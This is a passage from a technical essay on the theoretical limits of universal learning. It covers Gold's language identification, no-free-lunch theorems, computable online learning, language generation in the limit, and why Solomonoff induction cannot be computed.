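Zaffora Blando describes the main published replies. Simon Huttegger rejects the comparison, arguing that topology is a theory of closeness and limits and probability is a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason to expect a general principle that connects them. Other philosophers would change Bayesianism. Brian Weatherson would represent beliefs by a set of probability measures instead of one. Elga, and separately Nielsen and Stewart, would give up countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

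Zaffora Blando studies learners whose priors give every finite string a positive probability. She shows that such a learner converges to the truth on a co-meagre set if finite data can verify or refute the answer to the question. For example, a learner with a fair-coin prior is certain that a 1 will eventually appear, and it is wrong only about the sequence 000…. The same holds for questions that a learner can decide in the limit. But for every computable prior of this kind, there is a slightly harder question on which the learner is right only on a meagre set. One such question is whether the sequence is random relative to the prior, meaning that it passes every computable statistical test of a certain kind, and the learner remains certain that the sequence is random in this sense.

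Huttegger's reply seems right about the word "typical", since by the topological standard even a fair coin's normal behaviour is atypical. But part of Belot's charge doesn't depend on topology. A Bayesian is certain of eventual success in easy and hard problems alike, so an overseer can't treat this certainty as evidence that the learner is reliable. Belot illustrates this with theorems by the statistician David Freedman. An easy problem is learning the unknown bias of a coin, where any prior that rules out no range of biases will lead to the truth with probability 1, whatever the bias is. A harder one is learning about a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, where some priors that are just as broad settle on a false hypothesis.

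### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems also limit universal learning, but they do so by averaging over environments. Wolpert (2021) reviews them in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. In the basic version, an unknown target function assigns an output to each of finitely many inputs. The learner sees the outputs for some of the inputs and is scored only on the rest. For a broad range of scoring rules, every learning algorithm has the same expected score when we average over all possible target functions with equal weight.

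The prediction game works the same way. There are 512 sequences of nine bits. Among those that share any given opening string, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every predictor averages 4.5 errors over the 512. The copying predictor makes only one error on 011011011, so it averages slightly more than 4.5 on the other 511.

Wolpert says the theorems don't assume that the real world gives all functions equal weight. A further version averages over all priors and shows that, loosely speaking, there are as many priors for which algorithm A beats algorithm B as the other way round. So anyone who defends a particular algorithm on the grounds that the world is not uniform has to say in what way it is not uniform.

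The diagonal argument involves no averaging, and it still works if we exclude every sequence without a pattern. Most sequences in the no-free-lunch average have no pattern, since fewer than 0.1% of million-bit strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. If we give simple sequences more weight, some predictors do better than others on average, but every computable one still has its diagonal sequence. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to the uncomputable learner that works through a list of all computable sequences, but that learner is still wrong in half the rounds on average over all strings of a given length. Belot calls results like Wolpert's "measure-relative" and results like Putnam's "absolute". Confusingly, some textbooks also use "no free lunch" for an absolute result, that every learner fails on some task at which another succeeds.

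Wolpert stresses that his theorems allow many free lunches, because they compare only each algorithm's average score, and the errors of different algorithms may still be related in useful ways. Over all strings of length N, Leshem's program averages N/2 expected errors, as does each of its rivals. Yet it never falls far behind any rival that joined early, and on some strings it beats that rival by almost N errors. The averages can be equal because the program does slightly worse than the rival on many strings and much better on a few.

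## Learning a rule exactly from examples

The results so far mostly concern predictors, which only have to guess the next bit. An overseer may want to know that a system has learned the correct rule, not just that it has guessed well. A learner that must work out a rule from examples can fail however much computing power it has, because the examples may not contain enough information to identify the rule.

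### Gold's model

E. Mark Gold introduced the standard model of this task in 1967 to make precise what it means to be "able to speak a language". A language here is any set of strings over a fixed alphabet. An adversary picks a language from a class that the learner knows and lists the language's strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every string in the language must eventually appear, and no other string may. After each string, the learner names a language, for instance by giving a grammar or a program that recognises its members. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles for good on a correct description. This is identification in the limit with sets in place of sequences.

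A learner that always guesses the same language identifies that language, so the model is only interesting for classes of languages. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives the class of all finite languages as a simple example of a learnable class. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far. If the language is {a, ab, b}, the guess becomes correct once all three strings have appeared, and then never changes. But the learner can't tell that it has finished, because a fourth string could still appear after a million repetitions of the first three. Gold's definition of success doesn't require the learner to know this.

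### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Suppose the strings are a, aa, aaa and so on, and the class contains every finite set of them as well as the set of them all. The adversary proceeds in stages:

1. List a over and over until the learner names {a}.
2. Add aa, then keep repeating a and aa until the learner names {a, aa}.
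3. Add aaa, and continue in the same way.

If the learner never names the current finite set, the adversary stays at that stage forever, so it lists all of a finite language that the learner fails to identify. Otherwise the adversary goes through every stage and lists every string, so the language is the infinite one. The learner fails on this language too, because it keeps naming one finite set after another and never settles.

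The theorem applies to many familiar classes. The regular languages, which machines with finitely many internal states can recognise, include all finite languages and many infinite ones. So do the context-free languages, which have grammars of the kind used for programming languages. Therefore, no learner can identify either class from a listing of members.

The adversary waits for the learner to guess the current language and then starts giving examples from a larger one, much as Putnam's construction waits for the predictor to favour a 0. Gold's proof applies to any function from finite lists of strings to guesses, whether or not a program can compute it, so more computing power would not help. The learner fails because every finite list of examples from the infinite language also fits a finite one.

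Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Generation in the Limit* that people have often taken such results as support for the "poverty of the stimulus" hypothesis in linguistics, which says that children couldn't learn a language from what they hear without strong innate biases. The theorem implies that a learner who must identify the language exactly, from members alone and in the worst possible order, has to start with a narrower class of languages. It doesn't show what narrows the class for children, or that children face a task this hard.

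### Telltales

The danger in Gold's model is that the learner overgeneralizes, guessing a language that contains all of the true one and more. No example can correct this error, because every member of the true language also fits the guess.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can avoid getting stuck in this way only if every language in the class has a telltale. A telltale for a language L is a finite set T of its members such that no language in the class contains all of T and is a proper subset of L. A learner can safely name L once it has seen all of T. If L is wrong, the true language contains T but is not a proper subset of L, so it has some member outside L, which will eventually appear and refute the guess. In Gold's class the infinite language has no telltale, since any finite set T of its members is itself a language in the class.

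Every language L in a learnable class must have a telltale, a finite set of strings in L that no proper subset of L in the class contains. Lange and colleagues derive this from an observation by the Blums. If a learner identifies L, then after some finite list of members of L, no further members of L change its guess. Otherwise the adversary could keep finding members that do change it, add the remaining members of L in between, and so produce a complete listing of L on which the learner never settles. The strings in the finite list form a telltale. If a proper subset of L in the class contained them all, the adversary could begin with the same list and continue with that language's other members, and the learner would keep guessing L forever.

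A learner can identify the class of languages that each consist of all the positive multiples of one whole number, such as 2 or 3. The learner guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. If the examples are 12, 18 and 30, it guesses the multiples of 12 after the first example and the multiples of 6 after the second, and the third leaves the guess unchanged. If the language is really the multiples of 3, an odd multiple such as 9 will eventually appear and change the guess to the multiples of 3.

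The telltale for the multiples of i is the single number i. Any language in the class that contains i consists of the multiples of some divisor of i, so it contains all the multiples of i. Each time the learner changes its guess, the new guess is a proper divisor of the old one, so at most three changes can follow a first guess of 12. But only a guess of 1 is certain to be final, and no number of examples can confirm a guess of 6, because the next example might not be a multiple of 6.

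This class also has a property Angluin called finite thickness, meaning each string belongs to only finitely many languages in the class. The number 12, for example, belongs to six of them, one for each of its divisors. Angluin proved that a class with finite thickness is learnable if a program can list its languages and decide membership in each. Finite thickness isn't necessary for learnability, because the class of all finite languages is learnable even though each string belongs to infinitely many of them.

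A small change to a class can make it unlearnable. A pattern such as 0x1x stands for all the strings made by replacing both x's with the same string, so it produces 0010 and 001101. If x can't be empty, a pattern is never longer than the strings it produces. Each string then fits only finitely many patterns, so the class is learnable. Lange and colleagues report that it was an open question for many years whether the class is still learnable when x may be empty, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not for alphabets of several sizes.

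### Labelled examples

Gold also considered a listing of all strings over the alphabet, each labeled as in the language or not. These labels remove the obstacle for every class whose languages a program can list and test for membership. The learner names the first language on the program's list that agrees with all the labels so far. As in the earlier search through a list of sequences, this works because every wrong language differs from the true one on some string, and that string eventually appears with its label.

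In the class that defeated every learner, the learner can name the infinite language until it sees a non-member, and from then on name the set of members seen so far. A single non-member rules out the infinite language, which no number of members could do.

The learner can also ask for labels. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that a learner that receives only members, but may keep asking whether strings belong to the language, can identify any countable collection of languages. The number of rounds it needs depends on the language but not on the order of the adversary's listing. This makes sense because the learner can choose the order in which it asks about strings.

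### Complete data and limited computation

Suppose the learner has to identify a computable function f and sees its values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. These values eventually rule out every wrong function. A learner with unlimited computing power can work through a list of all computable functions and name the first that fits the values so far. A computable learner can't do this because, by the earlier diagonal argument, no program can produce the list.

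The learner could instead list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. But if it waits for a slow program to finish, it may wait forever, and if it gives up, it may be rejecting the correct program.

No other method works either, even if all the values are bits. Suppose a learner could identify every computable sequence, and take any string of bits as the data so far. The learner must eventually settle on one program if only 0s follow and on a different program if only 1s follow. At least one of these differs from its current guess, so some finite continuation makes it change its guess. We can find one by trying all continuations in turn, then append it to the data and start again. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

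The proof resembles Gold's, but here the adversary hides nothing from the learner. The proof also works only against learners that are programs. If the learner were not a program, the adversary's sequence might not be computable, and failing on it would not count against the learner.

Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues give a simple example of this failure in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*. They use two classes of functions. The first contains the functions that are zero from some point on, and the second contains those whose value at 17 is the number of a program for the whole function. A computable learner can identify either class alone, but no computable learner can identify all the functions in the two classes combined.

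To study what a learner would need to overcome this limit, theorists give it an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. With an oracle for the halting problem, the learner can name the first program that produces all the data so far, because the oracle reveals which programs would never answer. Fortnow and colleagues point out that this learner keeps consulting the oracle forever, even after it has found the right program, and they prove that finitely many questions to this oracle are not enough. With an oracle that determines whether a program answers on every input, finitely many questions are enough. But no oracle is enough if the number of questions has a fixed limit.

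Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, showed that identifying every computable function is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a program always answers, where the decider may change its verdict finitely often. Given such a decider, the learner can, after n values, name the first program that currently has the verdict "always answers" and hasn't given a wrong value within n steps. Every wrong program before the first correct one eventually loses its favourable verdict or gives a wrong value, so the learner settles on a correct one. Adleman and Blum also showed that some oracles strictly weaker than a halting oracle are enough to identify every computable function.

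A single computable learner can meet a weaker standard for every computable function: after some point, each of its guesses is correct on all but finitely many inputs. Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof of this theorem, which is due to Leo Harrington. The guesses can keep changing, and so can the inputs they get wrong, so each new guess may still be wrong about the next value.

The table shows which problems a learner could solve with unlimited computation and which a computable learner can solve.

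| Class | Data | Unlimited learner | Computable learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of each number i | Members only | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite language | Members only | No | No |
| All finite languages and one infinite language | Labelled strings | Yes | Yes |
| All computable functions | All values | Yes | No |

Better data solve the problem in the second row, where information is missing, but not in the last row, where the data are already complete and a solution would take more computation than any program can perform.

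A learner with unlimited computation only needs the telltales to exist. Angluin's method for a computable learner also needs a program that lists each telltale's strings, though the program doesn't have to signal when a telltale is complete. Lange and colleagues report that no computable learner can identify certain classes, even though those classes have telltales. On these classes, a computable learner can still reach a point after which every guess is correct, but it may switch forever between different descriptions of the same language.

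Computability also limits how cautious a learner can be. A conservative learner keeps its guess until an example contradicts it, so it can never correct a guess that contains the target language and more. Lange and colleagues describe a class of languages that a computable learner can identify, but not conservatively. For each k, the class contains the language of all strings with k a's followed by any number of b's. If program k halts after s steps, the class also contains, for each m from 1 to s, the finite language of strings with k a's followed by at most m b's. A learner that need not be conservative can guess the infinite language while it runs program k, then revise its guess if the program halts.

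Suppose a conservative learner has seen the strings with up to m b's and guesses a language that also contains a longer string. If program k halted at step m or later, the language with at most m b's would be in the class, and the learner would keep a guess that is too large. The guess therefore shows that the program halts before step m or never halts. A computable conservative learner that identified this class would solve the halting problem, so none exists. Any computable learner that identifies the class must sometimes risk overgeneralizing.

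### Learning labels online

In most machine learning, the learner only has to predict labels, not name the rule behind them. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) studies this task as a game. In each round an adversary chooses a number, the learner predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and the adversary reveals the label. All the labels so far must fit some function in a known class, but the adversary may change which function that is. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

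If the class consists of the functions that give exactly one number the label 1, the adversary can label everything 0 forever, although no function in the class does this. The learner still succeeds by predicting 0 for every number except one it has already seen labelled 1. It makes at most one mistake, even if the adversary keeps choosing the same number. If the class contains all functions with finitely many 1s, no learner succeeds, because any finite set of labels fits some function in the class and the adversary can therefore reveal any labels at all.

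Kalociński and Steifer prove that some class can be learned, but not by any computable learner, even though a program can list all the functions in the class. They start from a tree of bit strings that a program can generate. The tree has only countably many infinite branches, and no program can compute at least one of them. Every string in the tree, followed by endless 0s, is a function in the class. The adversary can follow the uncomputable branch, since each finite part of it fits some function in the class. A learner that need not be computable can go through a list of all the label sequences the adversary could follow.

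If a computable learner made only finitely many mistakes on the uncomputable branch, no matter how the adversary ordered its questions, then after some finite set of labels its predictions would have to match the whole branch. Otherwise, the adversary could always ask about a number the learner would get wrong. A program could then compute the branch by running the learner on those labels, which is impossible.

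This gap disappears if a single limit on the number of mistakes holds for the whole class. Kalociński and Steifer note that work from 2023 and 2024 proved that if a program can list a class and some learner has such a limit, a computable learner has one too. Without such a limit, a guarantee that mistakes will eventually stop may be one that no program can meet.

In practice the true rule may not be in the class. The usual aim is then for regret, measured against the best function in the class, to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Without limits on computation, any class learnable in the first sense is also learnable in this one. Kalociński and Steifer show that this is false for computable learners. For each learner n that always answers, their class contains an "evil sequence" of n zeros and a one, followed by bits that contradict all of that learner's predictions. No program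 that always answers can learn this class. But a program that is allowed to run forever on some inputs can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, which leaves finitely many learners to consider, and then work out which one the labels contradict.

This program relies on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses it considers. If the assumption is false, the program may never return another prediction. Kalociński and Steifer prove that a computable learner can achieve low regret on a class exactly when some computable learner succeeds on that class and always returns a prediction. Every computably learnable class that a program can list meets this condition.

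### Producing new examples

A language model has to produce valid text, but it doesn't have to state the rules of the language. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed Gold's model to reflect this. The adversary still lists the members of an infinite language, but the learner now outputs a string in each round. It succeeds if, from some round on, every string it outputs is a member that the adversary has not yet listed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan called this generation in the limit and proved that it is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages.

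If each language is the set of multiples of some number, a learner that has seen only 12 can output 24, which is valid whether the language is the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Generation also works where identification is impossible. Suppose the collection contains the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upwards. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many of the smaller languages, so the set of all integers has no telltale, and no learner can identify every language in the collection. But a learner that always outputs an integer larger than any it has seen will never make a mistake.

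The general method also moves towards smaller languages. In round t the learner considers the first t languages on the list and discards those that don't contain all the examples. It then finds the last remaining language that lies inside every remaining language before it on the list, and outputs a new member of that language. Once the examples have eliminated every earlier language that doesn't contain the true one, the true language passes this test. Any later language that passes must lie inside the true one, so the outputs stay valid even if the learner never identifies the true language.

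With this method, the learner may cover only a small part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for most collections, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, cannot learn from random examples to eventually produce all the unseen members and nothing else. If the range of possible outputs eventually matched the language exactly, and a program could test which strings are in that range, a learner could use that test to identify the language. In the example with integers, a generator that only moves upwards misses every negative number the adversary hasn't listed, and one that moves downwards may pass the lower end of the language.

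With labelled non-members, valid generation with full coverage is possible for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after a language model's initial training may reduce false outputs for this reason. Their suggestion is plausible, but the theorem concerns learning in the limit and doesn't establish how much a realistic amount of feedback would help. Whether a learner sees only members or strings labelled as members and non-members also matters for detecting hallucinations and for safe generation.

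Partial coverage is easier than full coverage. Kleinberg and Wei's *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) builds on their earlier proof that a valid generator can always cover at least half of the language in the long run, measured over the first n strings in a fixed order. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can keep listing the earliest string that neither it nor the generator has used.

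A generator can produce almost all of a language and still leave long gaps. Suppose it produces every whole number except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for each k. The share of the first n numbers that it produces approaches 1 as n grows, but the gaps grow longer without limit. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some countable collections, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the language almost uncovered. If nearby strings have similar meanings, whole topics would be nearly absent from the output. Like Gold's theorem, this is a worst-case result, and they also describe collections for which a generator can avoid such gaps.

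Errors in the data can also make generation impossible. Bai and colleagues construct a collection for which a learner succeeds if the listing is perfect, but no learner succeeds if the adversary may add a single false string or leave out a single true one. They also describe two collections that are each easy to generate from, but no learner can generate from their union, where it doesn't know which collection the language comes from. Every language in the first contains all the integers from some point upwards, so the learner can output 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every language in the second contains all the negative integers, so the learner can output −1, −2, −3 and so on.

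These results depend on uncountable collections. A countable collection stays countable when we add every version of its languages with finitely many extra or missing strings, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies to the larger collection. Once all the false strings have appeared, any new output from the altered language also belongs to the true one. Languages that programs can recognise form a countable collection, so finitely many errors can delay success on them but not prevent it.

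The delay can be very long even with perfect data. Arenas and colleagues study how many different examples a generator needs before it can be certain of producing valid output, whatever the language and the order of examples. If two languages share exactly 100 strings and the adversary lists those first, no unseen string belongs to both, so the generator has to guess which language is the true one. In general, m examples are enough exactly when no group of languages in the family has a finite overlap of m or more strings.

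For a finite family of regular languages, the number of examples required can grow as a double exponential in the size of the family. With three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with at most ten states, the upper bound is 2^1000 examples. The lower bound has a similar form, so this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For a simpler subclass, in which membership depends on counts of short substrings, the growth is a single exponential. For the patterns without empty replacements, the growth is at least exponential, even though a learner can identify them in the limit. These bounds are for an adversary that shows the learner the whole overlap first, and random examples would often separate the languages much sooner.

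For context-free languages, no program can calculate a number of examples that is sure to be enough, even when there are only two candidate languages. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into a pair of grammars whose languages overlap only in strings that record the program's complete run. Each step in the record ends with one of two interchangeable markers, so a program that halts after t steps gives an overlap of exactly 2^t strings. If a program halts after 50 steps, the adversary can list about 10^15 examples before the learner sees one that separates the two languages. Anyone who could calculate a sufficient number of examples from the grammars would know how long to wait before concluding that the program will never halt, which would solve the halting problem.

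## Solomonoff induction: how it avoids the diagonal argument and where the argument returns

The universal learner that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 averages the predictions of every hypothesis, rather than working through a list and following the first one that fits the data. A simple bound limits its cumulative loss.

### A mixture of all computable hypotheses

Put the hypotheses in a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, each a probability measure over sequences, and give hypothesis i a positive starting weight w(i), with weights that add up to at most 1. The mixture gives a string x the probability

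ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

and its probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

In a simple example, the mixture ξ has three hypotheses: a fair coin with weight 1/2, the repeating sequence 011011… with weight 1/4, and endless 1s with weight 1/4. After the data 011, the coin contributes 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, the repeating sequence contributes 1/4, and endless 1s contributes 0, so ξ(011) = 5/16. The repeating sequence now has 4/5 of the total weight and the coin has 1/5, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

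The regret bound takes one line. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis i − log₂ w(i)

on every string x. A hypothesis with weight 2^−20 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 20 bits, whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten billion and whatever produces the data. If that hypothesis is a computable sequence and the data follow it, its own loss is zero and the mixture's total loss never exceeds 20 bits. Each round in which the mixture gives the true bit a probability of one half or less costs at least one bit, so there are at most 20 such rounds.

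*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) states a similar bound for data that involve chance. The squared difference between the mixture's probability of a 0 and the true one, summed over infinitely many rounds, has an expected total of at most half the natural logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of the true measure. For w = 2^−20 this is about 6.9, so on average the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 in fewer than 700 rounds.

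There are only countably many computable measures, so they can all be put in a list, and the mixture over that list converges in every computable environment. But by Putnam's theorem the mixture can't be computable. If it were, its diagonal sequence would also be computable and would have some weight in the mixture, say 2^−20. The bound would then cap the loss on that sequence at 20 bits, while the construction forces a loss of at least 0.68 bits per round, a contradiction after 30 rounds. As Sterkenburg reports, Solomonoff already knew in 1964 that no program could compute this mixture. The reason is that no program can list and run every computable predictor without including anything else. A program can still mix any smaller class that it can list and run, as Leshem's does.

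### Programs that may never finish

Solomonoff's other models, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, avoid this problem by enlarging the class to include all programs, even those that sometimes run forever. Listing them is easy because it only requires checking which texts are valid code.

The diagonal argument doesn't work on this larger list. The diagonal program takes a number n, runs program n on the input n, and adds 1 to the answer. It is itself on the list, as program number d. If it returned an answer on the input d, that answer would have to equal itself plus 1, which is impossible. But there is no contradiction, because the program runs forever on that input.

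Such programs give probabilities if a machine reads coin tosses as its input and writes output bits that it can never erase. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. If the machine writes 011011… whenever its input begins with a certain 30 bits, those inputs contribute 2^−30 to the probability of every opening part of that sequence. Shorter programs contribute more, which is why Solomonoff's defenders associate the method with Occam's razor.

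Some inputs make the machine write a few bits and then run forever without writing more. Suppose a machine copies its input if the first toss is 0, but writes a single 1 and then nothing more if the first toss is 1. Its output starts with 1 with probability one half, but starts with 10 or 11 with probability zero. Because some inputs stop producing output like this, M is only a semimeasure, which means the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions may add up to less than the probability of the string itself.

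A program can approximate M(x) from below by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Each time it finds a new input that produces x, it adds that input's probability to a total. The total never decreases and approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing, because an input that has produced nothing so far may still produce x.

Every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below comes from some machine of this kind, and a program can list these machines. A program can therefore also approximate a weighted sum of all these semimeasures from below, because the sum rises as the individual approximations rise. So the class contains a mixture of all its members. Solomonoff's M, defined with a universal machine that can imitate all the others, is such a mixture. It is universal, meaning that for every semimeasure ν in the class there is a positive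 weight w with M(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for all x. The class includes all computable measures, so the regret bound holds against every computable predictor.

The earlier diagonal construction doesn't work here because it has to find a bit to which the predictor assigns a low probability. The estimates of a probability only rise, so they can eventually show that it is high but never that it is low.

### The predictions are harder to compute than the probabilities

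To predict the bit after x, a user of M needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is the probability that this bit is 1. A program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but its estimate of the ratio may go up and down. If the current totals are 0.02 and 0.04, the estimate is one half. If the program then finds inputs with a total weight of 0.04 that produce x followed by a 0, the estimate drops to one quarter. Inputs that produce x1 could raise it again later.

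Sterkenburg proves that no method can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, Putnam's construction with the bits swapped would work against M, because it only has to detect high probabilities. A program would approximate, in parallel, the probability of a further 1 after no 1s, after one 1, after two 1s and so on. When one of these probabilities exceeded one half, the program would output the corresponding number of 1s, then a 0, and repeat the search from there. Each search ends because M converges on endless 1s after any finite string. The resulting sequence is therefore computable, yet M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half. M loses more than a bit each time, which contradicts the regret bound.

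Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, had proved the same result by a longer route. They also showed that the predictions are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, although we can't tell when it has. This remains true if we normalise M by rescaling its predictions in each round so that the two probabilities add up to 1. If we instead remove the contribution of stalled programs, the resulting predictions aren't even limit-computable for some universal machines.

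In practice, a user has to stop updating the estimate and act on the current one. If a program decides when to stop, the whole method is a computable predictor and has its own diagonal sequence. Anyone who has to follow a procedure could not use a stopping rule that no program could carry out.

A machine with a halting oracle could run Solomonoff induction, because anything limit-computable becomes computable with the oracle's help. But other prediction methods could use the oracle too, and a universal learner would have to compete with all of them. Every predictor computable with the oracle has a diagonal sequence that is also computable with it, so none of these predictors is universal at the new level. A mixture over the new class would need a stronger oracle, one that decides whether programs using the first oracle halt. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal proofs together rule out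 success at every level of this hierarchy of oracles.

### The sequence that defeats the ideal predictor

The ideal predictor M has a diagonal sequence too. Leike and Hutter define its next bit as 0 if M assigns 1 a probability above one half, and as 1 otherwise. M never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its probability for the first t bits is at most 2^−t and its log loss is at least one bit in every round.

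This sequence can't be computable, because M's loss on a computable sequence is finite. But a machine with a halting oracle could write it out bit by bit. Without one, a program can still guess the first million bits and keep correcting the guess, which will be right after finitely many corrections.

A defender can argue that the failure doesn't matter because, under log loss, no computable predictor does much better than M on this sequence. Take a computable rival with weight 2^−20 in the mixture. M's probability for the first t bits is at least 2^−20 times the rival's, and it is at most 2^−t, so the rival's loss is at least t − 20 bits. Over a billion rounds, the rival saves at most 20 bits compared with a predictor that always assigns probability one half. The sequence also counts as a typical result of fair coin tosses by a criterion of Levin's, which Hutter and Muchnik use as their definition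 of randomness. M's regret against the fair-coin predictor is bounded as well, so the probabilities M assigns to the bits that occur approach one half.

The reply is less convincing for someone who acts on outright guesses. If the sequence is built against the normalised predictor, the bit the predictor rates more likely is wrong in every round, apart from exact ties. Always guessing 1 would be right about half the time, because the sequence is random and so obeys the law of large numbers. The predictor's probabilities differ only slightly from 0.5, so someone who bets in proportion to them will do about as well as with a coin, but someone who acts on a probability of 0.5001 will be wrong every time.

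Partly predictable sequences are a harder test. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A simple program can predict the even-numbered bits with certainty. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) listed it as unknown whether Solomonoff's predictor would learn to do the same. The regret bound doesn't answer this because it limits only the total loss, and lower loss on the odd-numbered bits could offset higher loss on the even-numbered ones.

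*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) proves that the normalised predictor learns the copies. The result extends to any program that reads the data, always halts, and either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If every prediction it makes is correct, the normalised predictor eventually favours the same bits, whatever happens in the other rounds. This can fail without normalisation. Leike and Hutter rely on an earlier theorem that, for some sequence of paired bits, M's probability for the copy doesn't converge to 1.

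### Regularities that no program can produce

The rivals so far have all been programs, but in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai objects that a correct theory of induction should also allow for a world that isn't computable. Suppose an alien shows us a device and says it can tell whether any statement in a certain formal language is true. By Tarski's theorem, that language can't define its own truths, so nobody can describe the device in it. A form of Solomonoff induction whose hypotheses are all written in that language therefore gives the alien's claim zero probability. Most people would give the claim a small positive probability and would raise it after a long run of correct answers.

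The ideal predictor M does better than the objection suggests on the simplest device of this kind, a box that reports whether program 1 halts, then program 2, and so on. No program can produce the whole sequence of answers, so M gives it probability zero. But a short program can produce the first million answers if it contains the number of those programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to write down. It runs all million in parallel until that many have stopped, then reports that the rest never will. M's loss on the first million answers is therefore at most a few dozen bits plus a constant. The loss grows only logarithmically with the number of answers, so the error rate goes to zero. Dai is still right that the regret has no limit here, because someone who believed in the box from the start would beat M by an ever larger margin.

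Dai's second argument is harder to answer. For any probability distribution P over whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which P assigns a probability below 1/N, where N is some unimaginably large number with a short name. That number can be described in a sentence, yet someone using P would consider it practically impossible for a device to display it. Switching to another distribution only changes which number has this problem.

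In the discussion below the post, one commenter replies that the sentence can't be used to calculate the number, so Solomonoff induction is right to ignore it. Dai answers that we can't rule out that physics allows a device that finds the number. Another commenter would redefine "computable" to include whatever such a device can do, but this replaces programs with programs that have an oracle, which leads to the same hierarchy. Dai concludes that any formal theory of induction will have a similar problem.

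The objection counts against Solomonoff induction as an account of ideal belief. It counts less against the claim that the predictor does about as well as anything people could build, because people's methods are also programs. If a mysterious box really existed, its answers would also be part of the data. Later bits that depend on those answers by a computable rule would then be partly predictable, and by the theorem about selected bits, the normalised predictor would learn to use the box.

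### Random sequences where convergence fails

In random environments, the ideal predictor M converges with probability 1, which leaves room for exceptions. These exceptions might all be abnormal sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Hutter and Muchnik make "abnormal" precise using Martin-Löf randomness, the standard definition of a typical outcome. A sequence is random for a measure μ if M's probability for its first n bits never exceeds μ's by more than some constant factor. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test, and μ produces one with probability 1. Earlier publications included an incorrect proof that M converges on every random sequence.

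Hutter and Muchnik showed that the claim is false for at least some universal semimeasures. They build a sequence that is random for a fair coin by taking a 0 whenever M's probability for the resulting string of n bits is at most 2^−n, and a 1 otherwise. They then average M with a second semimeasure designed to fluctuate along this sequence. The average is also universal, and its predictions and M's can't both converge to one half, so at least one of the two keeps differing from one half by more than some fixed amount, in a share of rounds that doesn't vanish. Its total loss over n rounds still stays within a constant of n bits, because its good and bad guesses cancel out.

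*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) describes a later result by Lattimore and Hutter that covers every universal mixture. For each mixture, there is a random sequence of coin tosses on which its probabilities for heads and tails on the next toss don't both converge to one half. Saarinen extends this result and the earlier one from the fair coin to every computable measure that, for some ε above zero, always gives each bit a probability between ε and 1 − ε.

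A fair coin produces these sequences with probability zero, so the results hardly affect what a user should expect. They matter more for the choice between the two mixtures. Hutter and Muchnik also proved that the plain mixture over computable measures, which requires a list that cannot be obtained, converges on every random sequence. Neither mixture gives computable predictions, but the plain one needs no semimeasures. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has given up on computability would still prefer M, and the convergence result gives more reason to ask.

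### What approximations lose

Anyone who wants to use Solomonoff induction must approximate it, usually by limiting the length and running time of the programs in the mixture and raising the limits as more computing power becomes available.

Sterkenburg describes a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed for this plan in 2023. Solomonoff's predictor depends on the choice of universal machine, in effect a programming language, and different choices give different predictions. Defenders reply that the choice doesn't matter in the long run, because each version gives positive weight to all the others, so with probability 1 their predictions converge in any computable environment. None of these predictors is computable, but defenders reply that we can approximate them. The two replies conflict, because approximations need not converge with each other.

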